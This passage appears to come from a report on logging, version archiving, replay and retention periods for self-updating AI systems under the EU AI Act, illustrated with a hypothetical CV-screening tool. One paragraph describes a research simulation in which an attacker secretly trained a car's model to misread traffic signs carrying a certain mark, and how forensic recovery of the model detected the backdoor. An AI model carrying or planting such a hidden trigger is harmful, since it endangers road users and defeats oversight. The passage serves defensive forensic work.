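This list assumes that one model produces each score. If the tool were an agent that ran a chain of searches, model calls and other steps, a single decision entry would not show which step determined the result. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, examined what someone would need in order to find that step, using a simulated chain of four steps in which one search was decisive and two steps had no influence.

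Mahale changed one step at a time and reran the later steps with new random numbers. A step with no influence then appeared to matter exactly as much as the decisive search, because the search came later and was also rerun. When Mahale reused the random numbers from the original run, the measured effect of the steps with no influence fell to zero, as it should. A provider can do this only if it has recorded those numbers. Even then, the decisive search also showed zero effect in about one run in ten, so a zero does not prove that a step did nothing.

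The chain is artificial, and Mahale did not test a deployed system. Still, the result suggests that the provider of an agent should log every step and, where possible, the random numbers used in it. Providers may also have a reason to start early. Mahale points out that the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the logging duty begins for Annex III systems.

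### Two logs that look complete

Suppose the company records 200 details of every application, including the full CV, each click and the processing time, but not the model's version identifier. In the last week of May, it sends 60 of the 1,200 CVs it receives to the June model as a trial and the rest to the old model. If an applicant from that week complains, nobody can tell from the log which model scored her CV.

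A list of release dates would not identify the 60 CVs in the trial. If it omitted the rollback of 11 June, an investigator would also attribute every later score that month to the wrong model. Without version identifiers, the company also can't separate the two models' scores to compare their averages. Both models scored applicants in the same week, so a clear difference would have pointed to the model rather than to a change in who applied.

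**Decisions but no updates.** Now suppose the company logs the version and score for every decision, but nothing else. The tool shortlists 24% of applicants over 50 in May and 17% in the first ten days of June. The entries show that the fall began when version 2028.06 replaced 2028.04, which the other log could not show. They do not show that the company had rejected applications with gaps in the work history, how the new version did in its tests, or whether the change plan covered it. An investigator might also suspect that someone had deleted the entries for version 2028.05, which in fact failed its test and never scored an applicant.

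The missing threshold change causes further confusion. The employer lowers the cut-off on 6 June, so the tool rejects an applicant with a score of 62 on 5 June but shortlists another with the same score on 7 June. Both log entries name version 2028.06, so the tool appears to have treated the two applicants differently for no reason. The employer could follow the tool's daily results with this log, but neither the employer nor the provider could use it to tell whether the June version was a substantial modification.

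## Recording the state of the system behind each decision

The screening tool's log shows that version 2028.03 gave CV 88213 a score of 41 on 14 March. Suppose the applicant suspects that the tool marked her down for a two-year gap in her work history. An investigator could test this by closing the gap in a copy of the CV and scoring it again. The log can't show the result, because it contains only the CVs that people submitted. The September model, now in service, may treat gaps differently, so the investigator needs to run the March version. The log identifies that version, but the investigator can run it only if someone has kept a working copy.

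### What determines a score

For the screening tool, the system state could include:

- the parameters of the ranking model;
- settings, such as the cut-off and the scoring weights;
- the instructions that tell a language model how to summarise each CV;
- stored memory, such as notes from earlier cases;
- reference data, such as the CVs of people the employer later hired;
- connected tools, such as a service that looks up professional qualifications.

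The company can write a numbered record of the system's state whenever any part of it changes, and put only that number in each log entry. If CVs are only ever added to the store, the state record can identify the store's contents by the position of the latest CV, say 48,210, because CVs added later cannot have influenced the score. If people can edit or delete stored CVs, the company needs dated copies of the store or a record of every change.

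*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an engineer would have to record to reproduce a language model's output bit for bit, including the software and driver versions, the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, the state of the random-number generator and the other requests that the server was processing at the same time. Even a complete record does not guarantee an identical result, but it helps an engineer find out why a replay failed.

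Most investigations don't need that precision. If a replay gives a score of 41.0003 instead of 41, the applicant still fails, because the cut-off is 67. The precision matters more for an applicant at the cut-off, since 66.9999 fails and 67.0001 passes.

Some parts of the state disappear much faster than others. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks them in the order investigators should collect them. The contents of the chips' memory vanish first, then the full text that the model received, then logs and reference data. Parameters and training data last longest. The provider usually holds the durable evidence, so the people who first notice harm are often the least able to get it.

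The ranking treats parameters as relatively stable, as they are in a locked model. But a tool that updates itself after every CV may overwrite its parameters thousands of times a day, so they would belong much nearer the top.

### Described but not preserved

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to describe most of the system state. The table lists its requirements, from the European Commission's edition, alongside what an investigator would still lack if the provider kept nothing else.

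| Part of the state | What the provider must describe | What the description can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | The system's version and its relation to earlier versions | The values of the parameters |
| Settings and instructions | The general logic and the main design choices | The cut-off and the exact instructions in force on a given day |
| Stored memory and reference data | Training data sets, with their origin and main characteristics | What the store contained when the tool scored a CV |
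| Connected tools | How the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems | What a tool returned in a particular case |
| Software and hardware | The versions of relevant software and the hardware on which the system should run | A working copy of the software |

Article 18 of the AI Act lists the documents a provider must keep available to the authorities, and the model is not among them. No provision of the Act appears to require a provider to preserve old parameters, reference data or software in working order. Other laws may require more. For example, China's device regulator tells makers to back up every dataset.

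A non-binding guide to technical documentation from Spain's AESIA (2025) goes somewhat further than the annex. It recommends a table that links each version of the system to the versions of its components. It also recommends that every test record name the versions of both the system and the data, and that providers who remove outliers from the data keep a sample of them. An investigator with these records would know a good deal about the March model but could not run it.

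### Three ways to keep an old version

After every update, the software archives a full copy of the system: the new parameters, settings, instructions, reference data and software environment. It gives the copy an identifier that later log entries use. Years afterwards, an engineer can load the copy and run the original CV. If the score is 41 again, the copy is very probably the right one, and the engineer can then test altered CVs.

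A saved copy of the model does not show how the model reached that state or what data went into it. The copy also cannot reproduce the decision if the archive contains only parameters and the reference data have since changed, or if the old software no longer runs on any available machine.

*Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026), a study of models that generate interactive virtual worlds, reports identical results on different chips of the same type. On chips of another type, the internal data diverged from the first step, although the final output stayed within set bounds. Even on one type of chip, an unnoticed downgrade of a software library could break the exact match, and only a byte-by-byte comparison would reveal it.

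**Periodic copies and a record of updates.** This method suits a tool that changes too often to copy each time:

1. Every night, the software saves a full copy of the model.
2. During the day, it records each update in order, with the examples it used, the random seed and the learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the parameters.
3. To recover the version that ran at 14:10, an engineer loads the previous night's copy and repeats the updates up to that time, in the same software environment.
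4. The engineer compares the result with a fingerprint that the software took at 14:10.

The nightly copy must include the optimiser state, the running averages that the training method uses to set the size of its next step. Two models with the same parameters but different optimiser states give the same scores, but they learn differently from the same new data.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this method on language models. Each update record took 32 bytes, and a separate file listed the training examples in order. On a single graphics chip with fixed software, replay restored all 2,775,208,960 values of one model exactly, along with its optimiser state. The paper's aim was to reconstruct a model as it would have been without certain training examples, but the same replay can recover an old version. Replay works only if the developer has recorded the training from the saved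 copy onwards, so a provider can't introduce it after a complaint arrives.

A successful replay shows that the recorded data and procedure produce this version, which a stored copy alone cannot show. But a single missing record, deleted CV or changed library can prevent replay from accurately rebuilding any later version until the next full copy.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte fingerprint, which changes if even one parameter in the file changes. After every change to the system, the software computes a fingerprint for each part of the system state and stores it in the state record instead of a copy of that part.

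If someone later presents a file as the March model, the fingerprint shows whether it is. It also shows whether two applicants faced the same model. But nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a model, so if the company has deleted the March parameters, the investigator learns only that the September model is different. The fingerprints don't show how different, because a tiny change to a model alters its fingerprint as thoroughly as a large one. A logged fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model produced the score, because the software could, through error or fraud, log one model's fingerprint while running another.

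Fingerprints work best alongside the other two methods. A stored copy is much more convincing if its fingerprint was already in the log on the day of the decision.

### Why replay needs the data order, seeds and software

Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so the order of the data matters. For instance, a model might have one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each new example. If the examples are 10 and then 0, the parameter goes to 5 and then to 2.5. If the same examples arrive in the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 5, so it ends up twice as large.

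*Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a large training system in which several processes loaded data in parallel and the order of the data varied from run to run. Runs with identical settings differed by about 0.5% in mean average precision, a measure of accuracy. Fixing the order, together with other stabilising techniques, reduced the difference to about 0.13%.

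Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed can give different numbers on different types of chip, so recording the seed alone is not enough to reproduce them.

The software and hardware matter because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the first two, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the last number changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then rounds 1.008 to 1.01. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences can grow over many updates.

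In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by fixing the order of every addition, the random numbers and the data stream. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model in 80,957 steps, saved a copy every 100 steps and published a fingerprint for each step. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and check the result, but repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible.

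Training this way cost about five times as much as standard training, so the developers could afford only a tenth as much text as a comparable model used, and their model did worse on most benchmarks. They work for Gensyn, the company that owns the software library behind the method, so they have an interest in its success. A fivefold cost might be acceptable for the screening company's much smaller ranking model.

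Replay also doesn't fully prove which data a provider trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, for any tolerance above zero, some pairs of datasets with no examples in common yield matching training logs. A dishonest provider could therefore, in principle, train on one dataset and present a log that points to another. Exact matching, as in OPEN-1B, probably makes this much harder. A provider could also give an outside party the fingerprint of its dataset before training starts.

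### Storage

A model with 100 million parameters at 4 bytes each takes up 400 MB. The screening company's monthly versions would need 4.8 GB a year, or 48 GB over ten years, which fits on a memory stick. Daily copies for ten years would take about 1.5 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The cost of storage is therefore no reason to delete the March parameters.

If the tool instead updates itself after each of 10,000 cases a day, saving a copy after every case would take 4 TB a day. A nightly copy would take 400 MB, but would preserve only one of the day's 10,000 versions.

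| Method for 10,000 updates a day | Storage per day | Storage over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full copy after every update | 4 TB | 14,600 TB |
| Nightly copy, update records and the day's CVs | about 2.2 GB | about 8 TB |
| Fingerprint of the parameters after every update | 320 KB | about 1.2 GB |

The second row assumes a training method that keeps two extra values for each parameter, as OPEN-1B's does. This raises the nightly copy from 400 MB to 1.2 GB. At 100 KB each, the CVs add another 1 GB, and the update records add less than 1 MB. If each update takes a tenth of a second, recovering the last version of the day takes about 17 minutes.

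Fingerprints take little space but some computing time. In the OPEN-1B run, computing one took about 6 seconds, in steps that typically lasted 28 seconds.

The company could also avoid the problem by collecting the day's cases and updating the model each night. It would then have one version a day to keep instead of 10,000, and the same model would assess all of a day's applicants. Unless the tool needs to learn within hours, this seems the better design.

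### Forty hospitals, 480 versions

Suppose the brain-scan company lets each of 40 hospitals adapt the software every month with its own scans, under a plan that allows this. That creates 480 versions a year, which take up 192 GB at 400 MB each. Storage is again manageable, but keeping track of the versions is harder. If every log contains only "version 4.2" as the model identifier, that number covers 40 different models in any month. An identifier such as 4.2-H17-2028.05 would include the base release, the hospital and the month of the local update.

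Responsibility for the copies can also be unclear. The adapted model may exist only on the hospital's computer, and the scans used to adapt it may never leave the hospital. The company has the base model and the training code, while the hospital has the data and the final parameters, so neither can replay an update alone. They should agree in their contract who makes and stores the copies, and the company should at least receive a fingerprint of each local version.

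If nobody saved a copy of the model, investigators may still be able to recover it from the computer's memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for models that keep learning on a device such as a car. The tool searches a copy of the device's main and graphics memory for the model's structure and parameters, then rebuilds the model on another computer. In laboratory tests, it recovered all 30 models, which had up to 94 million parameters.

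The team also simulated an attacker who secretly taught a car's model to misread traffic signs that carry a certain mark. Tests on the recovered models found the manipulation every time, while tests that used only inputs and outputs never did. This supports keeping the model as well as its log. However, a memory image contains only what is running when someone takes it, so a hospital that investigates a March scan in May will probably recover the May model.

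### Tracing the training data

An investigator can use a stored March model to show that the tool penalises gaps in a work history. To find out where the tool learned this, the investigator also needs the lineage of the data: which records went into each version, where they came from and how the company processed them before training. The online guide *Record-Keeping* suggests giving every dataset a unique identifier and every training run a number that links the data, the code and the resulting model.

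How far back the lineage goes depends on how the company retrains the model. If it trains each version from scratch on the latest twelve months of applications, the March model depends on one dataset. If it starts from the February model and adds new data, the March model also depends on everything that shaped February's, back to the assessed baseline. An unsuitable batch of data could then keep influencing the tool long after the company removed it from the current dataset.

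The tool also helps create its own training data. Recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highly, and the next version learns from the recruiters' decisions. Each hiring record in the training data should therefore name the version that ranked the applicant. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether a pattern came from the recruiters or from an earlier version.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into checks for assessors. The record-keeping checks include the lineage of models and datasets, and version control that makes earlier system states reproducible. The paper classifies these checks as controls, which examine processes and documents, rather than as tests. An assessor could therefore approve the records without anyone having tried to rebuild an old version. Rebuilding a randomly chosen version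 each year would be a stronger check.

### Models behind an outside service

If the screening tool sends each CV to another company's language model, the tool's provider can't copy the model's parameters or compute a fingerprint of them, but it can save what it sent and what came back. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for providers, including whether they save these inputs and outputs and whether the logs also record the outside component's identity or version.

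The company should save the exact request (including the instructions and settings), the full response, the time and the version name the supplier reported. An engineer can later feed the saved response into the company's own ranking code. If the code produces the score of 41 again, the company's part of the system worked as it did in March. The engineer still can't find out what the outside model would have answered for a CV without the gap.

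The version name is only a label the supplier chose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a supplier may silently update or retire a model between an incident and its investigation. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, reference data and serving conditions behind it. They describe this capability as missing and note that the AI Act does not define it.

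Researchers have proposed ways to supply part of that link:

- *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a certificate, backed by secure hardware, that ties each output to its input and to the model's parameters. The idea exists in research but not in commercial use. The closest products, from Anthropic and Google, sign a model's intermediate reasoning and not the whole process.
- *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents a chain of signed fingerprints for the model, the instructions, the inputs and the output. If someone changes the model or an input, the final signature is no longer valid. The inputs themselves can stay private.
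- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops a method for a server to prove to a client that it ran the agreed model.

All of these would show which model ran, but if the supplier retired the model, the screening company could no longer use it. A contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions running, or to store them for investigations, would therefore help more than a certificate alone.

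### Proposed decision records and forensic methods

Even when the provider has all the parts, it often keeps them in separate files. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. None combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links to other systems and the human oversight in one record. One format for clinical AI already includes the model's version and fingerprint.

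Solozobov's own format, the Decision Event Schema, has six groups of fields: the decision's context, its logic, the other systems involved, quality indicators, any human override, and the time. To save space, it allows a brief record for routine decisions and a full one for high-stakes decisions. This is risky for a hiring tool, because a rejection that looks routine when it is recorded may be the subject of a complaint months later.

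Solozobov assessed the format using published speed measurements of tamper-evident logging systems and did not test it in a working service. For a pure machine-learning system, the format records the circumstances of a decision but not the model's internal reasoning. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several AI agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it, and the protocol that would connect their logs still lacks a formal specification.

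A well-organised record can be legally sufficient without answering the question at issue. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but fail as evidence that human oversight was possible. For example, an entry might show that a recruiter confirmed a rejection, but not whether the screen displayed the reasons for the score.

The forensic proposals are at a similarly early stage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a starting point and have not evaluated it on a set of real investigations. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda from November, matches investigators' questions with the files that might help answer them. It notes that researchers have not yet evaluated whether methods for explaining a model's output produce useful forensic evidence. The replay and memory-recovery methods have better experimental support,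 but researchers tested them under controlled conditions, with software they had chosen themselves.

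## Deciding who keeps the logs and for how long

An archived copy of the March model is of little use if nobody can tell which applicants it scored. The log records this, but the AI Act lets companies delete the log long before they can delete the documents that describe the system.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body for ten years after releasing the system. Article 19 sets the rule on logs for providers, and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers in nearly identical terms. Both must keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as these are under their control, for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly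 data protection law, can change this. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change these periods.

Six months is the minimum. If complaints about a hiring tool often arrive after eight months, keeping its logs for only six is hardly appropriate to the tool's purpose.

The ten-year period suits a product that stays the same. Suppose the screening company releases its tool in January 2028 and retrains it monthly under its change plan. Planned updates do not create a new system, so the ten years arguably end in January 2038 for every version. The company could then discard the documentation for the December 2037 version about a month after installing it. It is also unclear whether each new customer restarts the period. Under a recital of the European Union's 2026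 amendment, the period runs from the first unit of a type and model, but only for the concession to systems already on the market. It seems safer to count ten years from the day each version leaves service.

Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 19 has no such rule for logs, so a bankrupt provider's logs could disappear when someone switches off its servers.

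Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the documentation and logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The AI Act sets no separate period for these records, so the period has to come from the financial rules. This applies to these institutions whatever the AI system does. A bank that uses the screening tool to hire cashiers would therefore file the tool's logs with its financial records, even though the financial rules may have no period that fits a job application. The cautious choice is to keep the logs for at least six months, because the Act does not clearly exempt banks from that minimum.

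### Records split between several companies

Suppose the screening tool runs on the provider's servers and uses another company's language model to summarise CVs. Three companies then each hold part of the record of one decision. The periods in the last column are invented.

| Part of the record | Holder | Duty to keep it under the AI Act | Holder deletes it after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score, tool version and cut-off | Screening company | Yes, as provider | 24 months |
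| Recruiter's reasons, typed into separate HR software | Employer | No, because the high-risk system did not generate them | 6 months |
| Exact version and settings of the language model | Supplier | No direct duty | 30 days |

The complete record exists for only 30 days, although the screening company keeps its part for four times the legal minimum.

The Act does not define "control". An employer that can download the log from the provider's website arguably controls it too, and would then have its own duty to keep the log. If the employer cancels its subscription and the provider closes the account, the employer loses that control and may lose the log. The contract should let the employer export the log before the account closes.

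The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a provider and its supplier is the natural place to set a common retention period, although the Act does not list retention among the agreement's contents. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and a retention clause would be useful in them. Suppliers of free, open-source components need no agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, but the provider can usually keep its own copy of open-source software.

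Control also shifts when an employer substantially modifies the tool and becomes its provider. Under Article 25(2), as amended, the original provider's duty to cooperate covers technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but the article does not mention logs from before the modification. Unless the two companies agree otherwise, those logs may stay with the original provider.

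### Periods under other laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after they release the last device under a declaration of conformity, or 15 years for implants. If the brain-scan company keeps selling its software under the same declaration, the ten years begin only when sales end. This rule suits a learning system better than the AI Act's period does. The Medical Device Regulation sets no general period for keeping logs of individual results.

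In the United States, the switch to ISO 13485 took effect on 2 February 2026, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*. Under that standard, makers must keep records for at least the device's lifetime, as the maker defines it, and no less than two years after release. The former rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also used the device's expected life and a two-year minimum, so the retention period has changed little. Makers of devices exempt from most of these rules must still keep complaint files, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. The rules apply to the maker's quality records, such as the test results for a retrained version, and set no period for a log of every scan.

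California employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, which is eight times the AI Act's minimum for logs. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced the requirement. The previous period was two years, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The four years run from the creation of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later. *AI and Employee Data* (2026), the California Employers Association's advice to members, calls the rule intentionally broad and suggests it may cover an employer's use of ChatGPT to draft reasons for a dismissal.

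The rule is narrower for training data. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) explains that an early draft covered everything used to train the underlying model and also bound companies that only sell such tools. The final text, in force since October 2025, covers data that go into or come out of a system in use, and data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. If the screening company tuned a copy of its model on one Californian employer's past hires, those hiring records would have to stay on file for four years, but the pooled applications used to train the standard model probably would not. The definition that Waddell and colleagues quote does not expressly mention the model version, so an employer could keep a score for four years without knowing which model produced it.

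The US federal minimum is shorter. Under the rule in eCFR's *Preservation of records made or kept*, employers keep hiring records for one year.

The table adds the European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which has separate periods for software versions and for decisions.

| Law | Documents | Logs and decision data | Start of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10 years | At least 6 months | Documents: release of the system. Logs: not stated, presumably the date of each entry |
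| EU Medical Device Regulation | At least 10 years (implants: 15) | No general period | Release of the last device under the declaration |
| US device quality rules since 2 February 2026 | Device's lifetime, at least 2 years | No period for individual results | Release of the device |
| California employment rules | 4 years | 4 years | Creation of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later |
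| EU Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | At least 10 years | Safety software versions: 5 years. Safety decisions of self-evolving machinery: 1 year | Documents: release. Versions: upload. Decisions: collection |

### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation expressly covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a warehouse robot that learns when to slow down near people. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way, and must prevent the robot from learning settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation.

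Annex III contains two recording duties. The control system must be able to log interventions and every version of the safety software uploaded after release, for five years after the upload. A self-evolving machine must also record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and those data must remain available for one year. A separate section requires the machine to identify its installed safety software at any time and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

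The five-year period starts when someone uploads a version, not when the version leaves service. If the robot runs a version uploaded in February 2027 until 2033, the duty to keep its log entry ends in February 2032, while the software is still in use. Learning on the robot itself involves no upload, so the version log could show one entry for five years while the robot's behaviour changed every week. The duty to collect evidence of changes may cover such learning, but that duty has no retention period.

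Both recording duties exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when an authority asks. A worker injured by the robot may therefore find it hard to get the data, and the decision data may no longer exist after a year.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change these periods or the start date. It moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, so Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26(6) of the Act do not apply to the robot. Under the provisions reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 19 on logs. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules to be reflected do not include Article 18, but the Machinery Regulation already has its own ten-year period for documents. They do not include Article 26 either, so the warehouse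 that uses the robot may never have its own duty to keep logs. Until the new requirements apply, manufacturers have only the periods in the table.

### The conflict with data protection law

A log entry that points to one applicant's CV is personal data, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs, use them only for compatible purposes and keep them no longer than necessary. The rule on purposes matters especially for a learning system, because a stored application can serve both as evidence and as training data. A company that keeps applications for two years to answer complaints can't assume that it may also train on them.

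An applicant can ask the screening company to erase her data, for example because the company no longer needs it. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that another law requires the company to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. Article 19 of the AI Act requires the company to keep logs unless data protection law provides otherwise, so each law has an exception for the other. The first six months are fairly clear, since the GDPR sets no shorter period for logs. After that, the company has to show why its longer period is appropriate or why it needs the entry for a possible claim. The logging duty begins in December 2027, and the company can't rely on it before then.

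The AI Act itself sometimes requires deletion. Police who use face recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect must delete the personal data linked to that search if a judge or authority then refuses permission. A provider that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The second rule suits a single correction better than monthly retraining, where each new version needs another test.

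**Erasing a training record.** Suppose an applicant asks the company to erase an application that several versions of the model learned from. Erasing it removes its influence from the next version only if the company trains each version from scratch. Archived versions retain that influence either way.

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased but does not mention models, so whether a company must remove a job applicant's data from a trained model depends on whether the parameters contain it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities have to judge how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The Board also accepted that an authority may order a developer to delete a model it built unlawfully, but did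 not settle what follows from one person's request. A small ranking model probably doesn't let anyone recover an individual CV, though the company should test this, but a language model trained on CVs might repeat parts of them.

A tool that compares applicants with stored CVs is a clearer case, because the store contains the CV itself. If the right to erasure applies, the company must delete the CV from the store and probably from the dated copies it keeps for investigations. The deletion slightly changes the tool for later applicants, and nobody can exactly reproduce an earlier score that depended on the deleted CV.

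Erasure also affects how the company should preserve old versions. Deleting one application can make it impossible to rebuild an old version by replaying its updates, but a full copy of the parameters still works, unless the parameters also count as personal data. If the company decides to remove the applicant's influence from the current model, it should test the result against the assessed baseline and log the change like any other. The log entry can record the removal of one application without naming the applicant.

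### Keeping less personal data

The company could replace names in the log with codes and store the key elsewhere. This limits the damage if someone steals the log, but the entries remain personal data for anyone who can use the key. If the company destroys the key after six months, it can no longer find the entry for a person who complains in the eighth month. The full text of a CV may also identify its author even if the name is removed.

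If the company keeps records in separate stores, it can set a different retention period for each. CVs could go in one store, decisions in another, and update, test and rollback entries in a third. The third store contains almost no personal data, so the company can keep it for ten years without much difficulty. Separate stores make the system more complicated, because shared identifiers must keep working while the company deletes records from each store on a different schedule. After the company deletes a CV, nobody can score it again unless the applicant still has a copy.

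Aggregated records contain only totals, such as how many applicants over 50 each version scored and how many it shortlisted. They can show a pattern years later but can't be used to review one applicant's case. The company also has to choose in advance what to count. If it counted applicants only by age and sex, nobody could later use the totals to check how the tool treated people with gaps in their work history. Totals for small groups can also reveal individual results. If three people over 60 applied and the total shows that none made the shortlist, anyone who knows they applied knows they were rejected.

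### A complaint after the logs have gone

Suppose the screening company and the employer both delete every log entry exactly six months after the tool writes it.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January | The company installs version 2028.01. |
| 20 January | The tool gives an applicant a score of 52. The cut-off is 67, and the employer rejects her the same day. |
| 1 February | Version 2028.02 replaces version 2028.01. |
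| 1 July | Both companies delete the entry for the installation of version 2028.01. |
| 20 July | Both companies delete the entry for her score. |
| 6 November | She complains of age discrimination after learning that a younger applicant with similar qualifications got the job. |

In November the applicant still has a right to an explanation of the decision, but most of the evidence for one is gone. The company still has its technical documentation and perhaps an archived copy of version 2028.01. If the applicant still has her CV, an engineer can run it through that copy to see what score it gets. But no log entry remains to prove that this version scored her in January, or to show which weights and cut-off the employer had chosen.

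Both companies kept every entry for six months and may believe that they complied, but an authority could find that this period was not appropriate for a hiring tool. Deleting the log could also hurt the employer in court. Under EU equality law, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, and the log might have been its best evidence. California would have required the employer to keep the data until January 2032, and even the US federal minimum would have required keeping it until January 2029.

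The timeline also shows a flaw in using one deletion rule for every entry. The tool records an update before it makes any decisions with the new version, so the update entry always expires before the decision entries. From 1 to 20 July, the log contained the applicant's score but not the entry showing what had changed in the version that produced it. If a version stayed in service for a year, its update entry would be deleted halfway through. The retention period for an update entry should therefore start when the version leaves service and last at least as long as the period for decisions.

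If she had complained in May, the companies would have had to stop automatically deleting her entries at once. She could also have asked for this herself, because the GDPR lets people require a company to keep data they need for a legal claim. Few applicants are likely to know about this right, and she would have had to ask before 20 July.

### Choosing a longer period

For individual complaints, the company can base the retention period on the latest date a complaint could reasonably arrive. Suppose applicants learn of a rejection up to one month after the score, national law gives them twelve months to bring a claim, and the papers take up to two months to reach the company. That makes 15 months, and a three-month margin for late or disputed cases brings it to 18. A company that sells in several countries could use the longest deadline for all of them or set a separate period for each,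 which keeps less data but is harder to run.

Patterns can take longer to appear. If the share of applicants over 50 that the tool shortlists falls from 24% to 17%, an employer needs data on about 520 such applicants from before the change and 520 from after it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An employer with 50 such applicants a month would need about 21 months of data, but a six-month log would cover only 300 of them. The comparison requires only totals, however, so it does not justify keeping every named entry for 21 months.

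A reasonable schedule for the screening tool might therefore be:

- CVs and decision entries, under codes and in separate stores, for 18 months;
- monthly totals for each version and group, for ten years;
- update, test, threshold and rollback entries, for ten years after the version leaves service;
- anything relevant to a complaint, until the case is over.

The provider, the employer and the supplier should agree in their contracts to keep their logs for 18 months, because the full record lasts only as long as the shortest retention period among them.

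Logs for the brain-scan software need to be kept longer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released after 9 December 2026, generally allows claims for ten years after release, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. National rules on patient records may also require hospitals to keep results for years, but a hospital that keeps a result without the software version will have the problem described above.

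The provider should write down its reasons for each retention period. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for record-keeping, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years. An authority could therefore find out in 2037 why the company deleted an applicant's entry in 2029.

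## Monitoring a learning system and acting on what the records show

The screening company could keep every log entry for 18 months and still not notice that its tool had gotten worse, because a retention schedule doesn't require anyone to read the entries. Separate articles of the AI Act require providers and deployers to monitor how a high-risk system performs and to act when something goes wrong.

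### Who has to monitor what

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The vendor of the hospital risk score would therefore have to check how its update affects the ward alarms that depend on the score.

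Recital 155, in the AI Act Explorer, gives the risks of systems that continue to learn as one reason for this monitoring duty, because monitoring helps providers address those risks in good time. Article 72 has no special rule for these systems and sets no monitoring interval. It requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, which suggests that a provider should check a tool that changes every month more often than one that stays fixed.

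Deployers have a narrower duty. Under Article 26(5), an employer must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

The provider writes the instructions, so it largely decides what employers look for. Useful instructions would name the figures to check, such as the share of each age group that the tool shortlists, and the level of each figure at which the employer should call the provider. The provider would need to review those levels with each update.

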